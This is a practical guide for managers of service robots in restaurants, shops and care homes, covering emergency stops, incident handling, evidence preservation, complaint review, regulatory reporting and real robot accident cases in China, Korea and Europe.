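Staff have to take over the robot's work as soon as it stops. In the restaurant, waiters carry the plates, and in the shop, assistants greet and serve customers without checking faces. In the care home, someone has to walk the rounds, which takes far more time, so the manager should decide in advance who will do it.

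European law supports the first row of the table. Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989) covers health and safety at work. Under Article 8(5), if workers or other people are in serious and imminent danger and a worker can't contact the superior in charge, employers must ensure that the worker can take appropriate steps, given their knowledge and the technical means they have. The employer may not put the worker at a disadvantage for doing so, unless the worker acted carelessly or negligently. In Great Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 gives similar protection.

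A night worker who has permission to stop the robot still lacks the "technical means" if they have no controller or if the app needs the manager's password, so they can't take the step that the employer should make possible under the Directive. The Directive covers only serious and imminent danger, so it doesn't protect a waiter who stops a robot because it annoys a customer. The manager has to give permission for that separately.

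### When stopping is itself a risk

Staff should be able to stop a robot in an emergency without having to think, but stopping some robots can hurt people. The manager can work out beforehand with the provider what staff should do in an emergency, and give them one instruction for each robot.

Stopping a robot is most clearly dangerous when it is holding someone up, for example while helping a resident out of bed. If its motors lost power, she could fall. The EU Machinery Regulation requires lifting machinery, including machinery that lifts people, to be built so that loads can't fall freely when the power fails or the operator stops the machine. A robot that meets this requirement leaves the resident hanging safely but perhaps uncomfortably. Staff therefore need to know how to lower her by hand and whether that takes two people. If she is in no immediate danger, they should support her or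 bring a chair before stopping the robot.

Humanoids have a similar problem because they fall over without power. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid can't simply cut its power in an emergency, as a factory robot fixed to the floor can. It has to run a backup program that keeps it balanced while it comes to rest. This doesn't always work, and *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) notes that when a robot is running fast or turning sharply, forcing it to stop upright can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way. The method it proposes stopped a simulated robot in 96.4% of 179,650 test situations but failed in more than 6,000, and in a real dining room such a failure could happen near customers.

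For a humanoid, the instruction could be "Get people back, then press stop." If the robot is already hitting someone, staff should press stop at once, because the robot's possible fall is then a smaller risk than letting it continue.

The factory study also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to its main protection, which combines the layout of the workspace with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone crosses them. A restaurant has no light curtain, so it relies more on the marked square on the floor. Staff who let a guest move the robot lose that main protection.

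If the home has cancelled its night rounds, switching off the patrol robot leaves nobody watching the residents. A care worker who knows this may hesitate to switch off even a robot that is blocking a doorway. The instruction should therefore join the two steps: "If you stop the robot, start the rounds." Staff also have to start the rounds if the robot stops by itself, for example because its battery is flat.

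A robot may also stop in a bad place, such as a fire exit. Staff need to know how to release its wheels and push it aside, and how many people that takes.

### A missed fall, from discovery to handover

In the earlier example, the patrol robot misses a resident's fall, and a care worker finds her behind her bed with a broken hip at four in the morning. The resident is in room 12 of a 20-room home, and the only other person on duty is the shift lead. The steps and times below are invented, and the home's own falls procedure and the ambulance service's instructions take precedence over them.

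At 4:00 the care worker uses the call bell to fetch the shift lead, and stays with the resident, keeping her warm and not trying to lift her. The shift lead phones for an ambulance at 4:02, and they both follow the emergency operator's advice before dealing with the robot.

At 4:10 the shift lead looks into the other 19 rooms, including the floor on the far side of each bed. Only the robot has checked those rooms, and it may have missed another fall for the same reason it missed the injured resident's. Staff can easily forget this step while they are attending to her.

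He phones the on-call manager at 4:20. He tells her that the robot missed a fall, that an ambulance is coming, that the other residents are safe, and that he needs another member of staff. She takes the robot out of service. He parks it by the office without resetting it, to preserve its records, and starts hourly rounds.

The manager stopped the robot instead of letting it run alongside the rounds because at 4:20 nobody knew whether it had missed one fall or stopped detecting falls altogether. Two checks are usually better than one, but tired staff might have taken a lack of phone alerts to mean that nobody had fallen. She can consider running the robot as an extra check once the provider has looked at it.

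A lone worker couldn't do all this, because she can't stay with the resident and check 19 rooms at the same time. A home with one person on duty at night, like the facility that Stegner and Mutlu observed, needs a second person who can arrive quickly, perhaps within 20 minutes. The lone worker phones that person straight after calling the ambulance service, then stays with the resident unless the operator advises otherwise.

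At 7:30 the day shift arrives. The shift lead reads out his note and hands it over:

> "We found the resident of Room 12 on the floor behind the bed at 4:00, with pain in her left hip. The ambulance left with her at 5:10. Staff last saw her at 10:30 pm. The robot sent no alert, and we don't know why or when she fell. I checked every other room by 4:20 and everyone was in bed. The robot is by the office. Don't restart or reset it until the manager says so. We're doing rounds every hour, and the next is at 8:00. The manager has spoken to her daughter and will ring the provider at 9:00."

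The note doesn't describe the problem as a malfunction, because the day shift might then wait for a repair when they need to move the bed. It also includes the time the next round is due. Otherwise the night shift could assume the day shift has taken over the rounds while the day shift assumes the robot has.

### Why staff hold back

This depends on staff being willing to stop a machine that their employer has paid for, and to report afterwards that they did. Most of the evidence on speaking up comes from hospitals and does not involve robots, but the reasons people stay silent are common in many workplaces.

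*The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety*, a review of research on nursing teams, lists fear of blame, punishment and job loss among the main barriers. It also names hierarchy, heavy workloads, reporting systems that are hard to use, and a lack of feedback. Psychological safety means feeling able to ask questions, request help and admit mistakes without being punished. According to *Speaking Up and Taking Action*, errors and near misses often go undetected when people are afraid to mention them.

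Some staff also keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. *Speaking up as an extension of socio-cultural dynamics in hospital settings*, a study of seven hospitals, cites earlier research that identified fear of reprisal and a sense of futility as barriers to speaking up. In *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, a survey of healthcare staff, participants felt fairly safe voicing concerns but less consistently encouraged to voice them. Citing earlier work, the paper also links resignation to staying silent. A care worker who has reported the mirror in room 12 twice and had no reply will probably not report it a third time.

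There is less evidence from care homes. Long-term care workers in *Navigating Workforce Challenges in Long-Term Care* wanted open communication and regular check-ins from management, but they were mainly talking about violence from residents. Agency workers and waiters on short contracts may have more reason to keep quiet than hospital nurses, because an employer can stop offering them shifts. But in *Staff Wellbeing and Engagement*, a survey of 314 allied health professionals (such as physiotherapists) at a Singapore hospital, some respondents also feared being blacklisted.

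Robots give staff another reason not to report a problem, which is that fixing it is quicker. Stiber and colleagues cite field observations of coffee robots in Japan, where workers met errors frequently, often daily, and had to work out for themselves how to fix them. A waiter who frees the delivery robot from the same chair leg six times a night is helping, but the manager will think the robot works. Reporting a problem has to take less effort than fixing it, for example just a mark on the tally sheet.

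The accidental dance in Cupertino is another kind of error that staff may hide. If an employee did press the wrong button, only that person could report it immediately, and the restaurant needed to know so it could lock the dance. A manager who asks why the wrong dance was one tap away from the right one will get a more useful answer, and hear about more such mistakes, than one who asks who pressed the button.

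Training staff to speak up isn't enough by itself. Evaluations cited in the seven-hospital study found that such training needs changes in the organisation alongside it. Managers can make some promises that they are able to keep:

- Nobody gets into trouble for stopping a robot in good faith, even if it turns out that nothing was wrong.
- Reporting an honest mistake, such as pressing the wrong button, doesn't lead to punishment.
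- Everyone who reports a problem hears within a week what the manager did about it, even if the answer is "nothing yet".
- Time spent on rounds or on carrying plates while the robot is out of use counts as work, and the manager adjusts the other tasks.

Managers can't promise anonymity when only one person was on shift. They also shouldn't promise that staff will never face consequences, because someone who sends the robot into a crowded aisle for a laugh has not made an honest mistake.

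Staff will judge these promises by what happens the first time somebody stops the robot at a bad moment, such as when the restaurant is full on a Saturday night. If the manager sighs and asks whether the stop was necessary, the next waiter will wait a little longer before pressing the button. A month without stops or reports may mean that the robot works well, or that staff are reluctant to stop it. The manager can find out which by watching the robot and staff at work for an evening.

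## What should happen after a report or complaint?

In the missed-fall example, the manager is due to ring the provider at nine in the morning. Before she does, she should copy whatever records she can reach and tell the provider in writing not to change the robot. A technician who installs an update remotely may remove both the fault and the evidence of it.

### What to keep, and why

| What to keep | What it can show | How it gets lost |
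|---|---|---|
| Robot logs, with scores and sensor faults | Whether the robot checked room 12, and what the software concluded | New entries overwrite old ones, or someone resets the robot |
| Alert records from the robot and the phones | Whether an alert went out but never arrived | Someone clears the phone |
| Video from the robot and from fixed cameras | Who was where, and what moved | The recorder reuses its disk after some days or weeks |
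| Software version, map and settings | Whether the robot would do the same again | The provider updates it |
| Photographs of the room or aisle | What blocked the robot's view or path | Someone tidies up |
| Staff notes, the rota and that night's briefing page | What staff saw, and what the manager had told them | People forget, or the manager replaces the page |
| The person's own account | What no machine recorded | Nobody asks |

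The robot, phones and cameras may keep slightly different time, so a four-minute difference between two clocks could be mistaken for a delay in answering an alert. A photograph of the robot's screen beside a phone showing the current time lets someone work out the gap between those two clocks later.

Video usually shows what a robot did but not why. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (People's Daily, 2026) describes a 2016 trade fair in Shenzhen where a robot drove into a glass stand and the broken glass cut a visitor's ankle. The organisers said that one of the exhibitor's staff had pressed forward instead of reverse. The manufacturer added that the robot's open face cover had switched off its obstacle sensors and that the operator had not pressed stop in time. A record of the commands and sensor states could show all three causes, even if a film of the collision showed none of them.

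Good video can still settle much of what happened. In November 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, China. 第一财经's *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026) reported that the girl's mother watched the museum's footage several times and said it showed the robot taking two steps under an employee's control, raising a leg and turning, while her daughter stood still. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026) reported that the museum accepted that the operator "did not properly judge the safe distance".

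The two sides then argued for months about money. The family put past and future costs at more than 420,000 yuan and later asked for 150,000, while the museum wanted an independent assessment of treatment the girl had not yet had. The company operating the robot offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical costs, as humanitarian help, not compensation. The family therefore needed medical records, photographs of the injury and receipts as much as the video.

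The manager should ask staff to write their notes separately, before they compare memories. The affected person should give an account in their own words. "What do you remember?" is a better question than "Did you trip on the blanket?", particularly for a resident with dementia, who may simply agree.

Copies of the incident records should be stored where few people can open them, with a note of who made them and when. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs of high-risk systems is too short when someone has been injured. In England and Wales, people usually have three years to sue over an injury, but for a child the three years start at 18, and for someone who lacks the capacity to bring a claim, they normally don't start until capacity returns. The home can keep the records of one incident that long without keeping every night's video.

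### A review that can change the outcome

Suppose the entrance robot reports a match, a shop assistant asks the customer to leave, and she complains that the shop has the wrong person. If software alone made a significant decision about her, the law lets her contest it. The shop should review the match in any case, because the robot may make the same mistake again.

The reviewer needs both pictures at full size, the assistant's note and the customer's account, as well as a record of who put the stored picture on the list, when and why, and how often it has been wrongly matched. It helps to compare the pictures before looking at the software's score, because a high score may make two different faces seem more alike. The reviewer should then check the ban itself, since the software may have identified the customer correctly even though the ban was a mistake or has expired.

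A reviewer who only confirms the output opens the same app, sees the same match and writes "system confirmed", so the customer's complaint has no effect on the answer.

These two reviewers are hard to distinguish in a survey. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked the outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The organisations were describing their own practices, and someone who glances at a screen may sincerely call that checking.

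A manager can test the review process by secretly including a few old decisions that the shop knows were wrong. If the reviewer upholds them, the process isn't working. A record of 40 complaints and no reversals is a reason to run this test, although staff may have caught the bad matches earlier.

The reviewer must be able to lift the ban, delete the picture, correct the record and offer compensation. If head office has to approve any of these steps, it is the real reviewer and should see the evidence, not just a recommendation.

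An independent review is harder to arrange in a small service. In the missed-fall example, the manager had cancelled the two o'clock check when the robot arrived, so she would be reviewing her own decision. Someone else should lead the review, perhaps the manager of another home or an outside adviser, but not someone who works for the provider, which has an interest in blaming the bed. The provider's engineers can explain the logs, but the reviewer should decide what follows from them.

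Staff cannot undo a missed fall as they can lift a ban, but the review can still correct the resident's record, establish how long she may have lain where she fell, and decide what the home owes her and what it will change.

In either case the person needs an answer that gives the outcome, the evidence behind it, what will change and where to go next. An invented reply to the customer might read:

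> "You were right. I compared the two pictures and they show different people. The assistant relied on the match without checking it, which was our mistake. I have deleted the record of the match and the stored picture, which was too blurred to use. I am sorry, and you are welcome in the shop. If you are unhappy with this answer, you can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office."

The manager should save any records needed for the investigation before deleting anything, and tell the customer if the shop has to keep a copy. If the reviewer upholds the match, the letter needs more detail than "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands", because the customer has to know what to dispute.

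In England, someone unhappy with a care home's reply to a complaint can go to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, even if they pay for their own care. The Care Quality Commission invites reports of poor care but doesn't settle individual complaints.

### Which incidents go to outside bodies?

A report to the provider doesn't replace a report to a regulator. The table lists the main reporting routes. Deadlines and forms change, so the manager should check the regulator's page when there is something to report.

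| Event | In the UK | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related injury | The employer, or whoever controls the premises, reports to the Health and Safety Executive's system (Great Britain) | The employer reports workers' accidents under national law; rules for customers vary |
| Death or serious injury of a resident | The care company notifies the CQC without delay (England) | National care rules apply |
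| Serious incident with a medical device | The manufacturer reports to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA; a care home can use the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme | The manufacturer reports to the national authority |
| Unsafe consumer product | The producer or distributor tells the authorities, usually local Trading Standards | The manufacturer reports serious accidents through the Safety Business Gateway |
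| Breach of personal data | The controller tells the ICO within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The same, to the national data protection authority |
| Serious incident with high-risk AI | No general equivalent | The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days |

Under Britain's injury reporting rules, known as RIDDOR, a business must report a customer's injury if a work-related accident sends the customer straight from the scene to hospital for treatment. If a delivery robot breaks a diner's wrist and an ambulance takes him to hospital, the restaurant must report it, but it needn't report a bruise. The restaurant must also report a worker's injury if it is on a list of serious injuries or keeps the worker from their normal work for more than seven days.

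It is less clear whether the missed fall is reportable under RIDDOR. The resident went to hospital, but the robot didn't make her fall, and a fall with no link to how the home works isn't reportable. It probably would be if she had tripped over the robot or the home had ignored her care plan. The home must notify the CQC either way, because a broken hip is serious enough by itself. It must also tell the CQC about safety devices that fail for more than 24 hours, if this threatens safe care. It is uncertain whether a patrol robot counts as such a device, but a home that has replaced its night rounds with one would struggle to argue that it doesn't.

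A data breach is a security failure through which data are lost, altered or disclosed. Sending the video of a resident's fall to the wrong family is a breach, and wiping the only copy of her records may be another. A false match isn't normally a breach, even if it breaks data protection law.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health, and breaches of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report a death within ten days. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In practice, these duties presumably start when the high-risk rules begin to apply, which is December 2027 for the entrance robot. A discriminatory series of false matches could then be reportable even if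 nobody was hurt.

Article 73 won't apply directly to the delivery robot's collision avoidance, because the EU moved machinery out of that part of the Act. For high-risk medical devices, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, since device law already requires reports of injuries.

The gap may be wider in China. Zhang Li, a law professor quoted in People's Daily, proposes safety assessments and accident-reporting requirements for humanoid robots entering shopping centres, schools and care homes.

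### Two children hurt by delivery robots

In March 2024, a delivery robot knocked down a child under four who was running in a restaurant in Chaozhou, in southern China, and cut the child's left brow. People's Daily reports that the restaurant paid part of the medical bill and waived the cost of the meal, but couldn't agree on compensation with the family, who sued for a little over 10,000 yuan.

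The family said there were no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch her child and had gone with them to hospital. The court found that the restaurant's evidence did not prove it had met its duty to keep customers safe. It also found the guardian at fault for poor supervision and made the restaurant bear 50% of the loss.

The restaurant's staff may have warned the mother, as they later said, but a dated photograph of a sign, a training record or a note written that evening would have been stronger evidence than their word. Even proof of the warnings might not have been enough, because telling a mother to watch her child does not change the robot's route. The judge later recommended clear signs, better routes, regular maintenance, staff training and reminders to customers about where the robot travels.

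An English court might divide the responsibility differently. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 requires businesses to expect children to be less careful than adults, and a parent's carelessness doesn't generally reduce the damages a child can recover. The restaurant could instead ask the court to make the parent contribute to those damages.

In the second case, nobody has established who was at fault. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reports that on 14 November 2026 a boy collided with a robot carrying galbitang, a hot short-rib soup, in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea. The soup spilled and caused second-degree burns on his arm. A television programme showed the restaurant's camera footage later that month.

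The boy's guardian alleges that the restaurant should have covered the soup or put it on a lower shelf, and says the boy was not running or playing. The guardian was negotiating with the restaurant's insurer and pursuing a criminal complaint. No reply from the restaurant appears in The Korea Daily, Herald Business's *서빙 로봇에 부딪친 아이, 갈비탕에 화상…“형사 고소 진행중”* (2026) or iNews24's *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어…"형사 고소 진행중"* (2026).

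The reports describe the same footage slightly differently. In The Korea Daily, the boy looks back and keeps walking without looking ahead. In Herald Business, the robot comes closer while he looks back, and they collide as he turns to go on. The robot's logs could help establish what happened if they record its speed, when it detected him and when it braked.

The complaint about the soup doesn't depend on any of this. A robot that brakes perfectly may still spill an open bowl, and an adult can walk into the robot too. A restaurant can put lids on soup tonight without admitting fault or waiting for the logs.

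### Who has to hand over the evidence?

An injured person often has a video of the accident but not the data that would explain it. Zheng Fei, a law professor quoted in People's Daily, points out that companies hold the technical data and operating logs, so victims have a harder time proving fault and causation.

China's highest court addressed this in September 2026. The Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), an opinion that guides lower courts in AI disputes, gives the injured person three kinds of help in Article 17:

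- They can ask the court to collect evidence that they can't obtain for objective reasons.
- They can ask the court to preserve key technical evidence, and the court should consider this promptly.
- If the other side controls the evidence and withholds it without good reason, the court may accept what the injured person says it would show.

Article 18 requires courts to examine closely whether electronic data are authentic and complete, from creation to storage and transfer. A provider's edited summary of a log is therefore weaker evidence than the original file.

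The opinion leaves most liability law unchanged. Unless another law provides otherwise, the injured person has to show fault. Hunton's *China’s Supreme Court Issues Guidance on Adjudicating AI-Related Disputes* lists the factors courts weigh, including how autonomous the system is, what precautions the companies took, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. For example, a restaurant that knows children run down the aisle can foresee a collision with its robot.

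Producers and sellers are liable for defective products under separate rules. Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI* explains that the court puts special emphasis on whether they described the product's limits truthfully and warned clearly of foreseeable risks. The manual the restaurant received is therefore evidence too. It counts against the restaurant if it said "never carry uncovered soup", but it may count against the provider if it showed a robot doing so.

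The EU's new Product Liability Directive also deals with withheld evidence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products, including software, put on the market or into service after that date. A robot already working in a restaurant normally stays under the old rules.

The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. Under Article 9, once they present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, so raw sensor readings may not be enough.

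If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut this. The EU rule is firmer than the Chinese one, which allows the court to draw that conclusion but doesn't require it. Article 10 can also help a claimant who, despite the disclosure, faces excessive technical difficulty in proving the claim, if they show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm.

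The Directive mainly covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A care home that only uses a robot isn't usually a defendant under it, and national law governs claims that the home was careless. After a missed fall, a family could therefore need the provider's data to show that the software was defective, and the home's rota to show that nobody else was checking. The Directive doesn't bind the UK, but English courts can also order disclosure, in some cases before a claim begins.

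### What goes back to staff

An investigation that ends with a payment may change nothing where the robot works. In September 2026, a police patrol robot in Goyang, South Korea, drove into a folding table and broke about 20 potted plants. 김 (2026), in *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'*, reports that the robot had not recognised the lower part of the table as an obstacle, and that insurance would cover the damage. Insurance can replace the plants, but whoever sets up the next market stall also needs to know that the robot can run into tables.

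Findings like this belong under "known errors" on the briefing page, with the date and what staff should do differently. The manager should tell every shift, including agency workers, and remove old copies of the page.

Sometimes it is better to change the place than the robot. A fence, for example, can protect people nearby no matter who is controlling the robot. In June 2026 a robot dog injured a two-year-old outside a shop in Wuhan. Her family said another child was controlling it. The shop told People's Daily that it would add a fence and mark out a separate area for trying the robots.

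Changing settings needs more care. In the example of room 12, the software gave the resident a score of 0.55, below the 0.70 threshold for sending an alert. Suppose the home lowers the threshold and the robot then catches all ten falls in 2,000 checks instead of nine, but raises false alarms on 4% of the other checks instead of 2%. Staff would get about 90 alerts instead of 49, and only 11% would be real instead of 18%. The home would find one more fallen resident, but staff would make about 40 more wasted trips. That may well be worth it, but moving the bed could fix the problem in room 12 with no extra alarms, so the manager should try that first.

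Either way, she should repeat the test with a dummy behind the bed before relying on the robot again, and check the other rooms. If she changes the bed, the threshold and the software together, she won't know which change helped.

世界新聞網's *女童看表演遭宇樹機器人踢斷牙、臉留疤 談了9個月終和解* (2026) reports that the family of the girl kicked by the Xiangyang museum's robot settled with the operating company after nine months, on undisclosed terms. It also reports that the museum reviewed its risks, adjusted its safety measures and continued the robot shows. The article doesn't describe the adjustments, so visitors can't judge whether they would prevent another kick.

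A manager should withdraw a robot if nobody can explain a serious error, if the remedy fails its test, or if the service can't supply the staff that safe use requires. The rental contract may make this expensive. ZDNet Korea's *서빙로봇 반납했더니 700만원 내라?"…위약금 주의보* describes a restaurant owner who rented a serving robot for 36 months at 500,000 won a month and closed after a year for lack of customers. The rental company demanded 7.3 million won:

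- 6 million for half of the remaining two years' rent
- 1.2 million to recover a discount
- 100,000 for installation that had been free

He closed for business reasons, but a similar clause could make a manager keep a robot she no longer trusts. Korean mediators can reduce a penalty that exceeds the company's real loss, though that takes time. Before signing, the manager should ask to pay no rent while the robot is out of use after a safety incident, and no penalty for returning it if the provider can't find and fix the cause.
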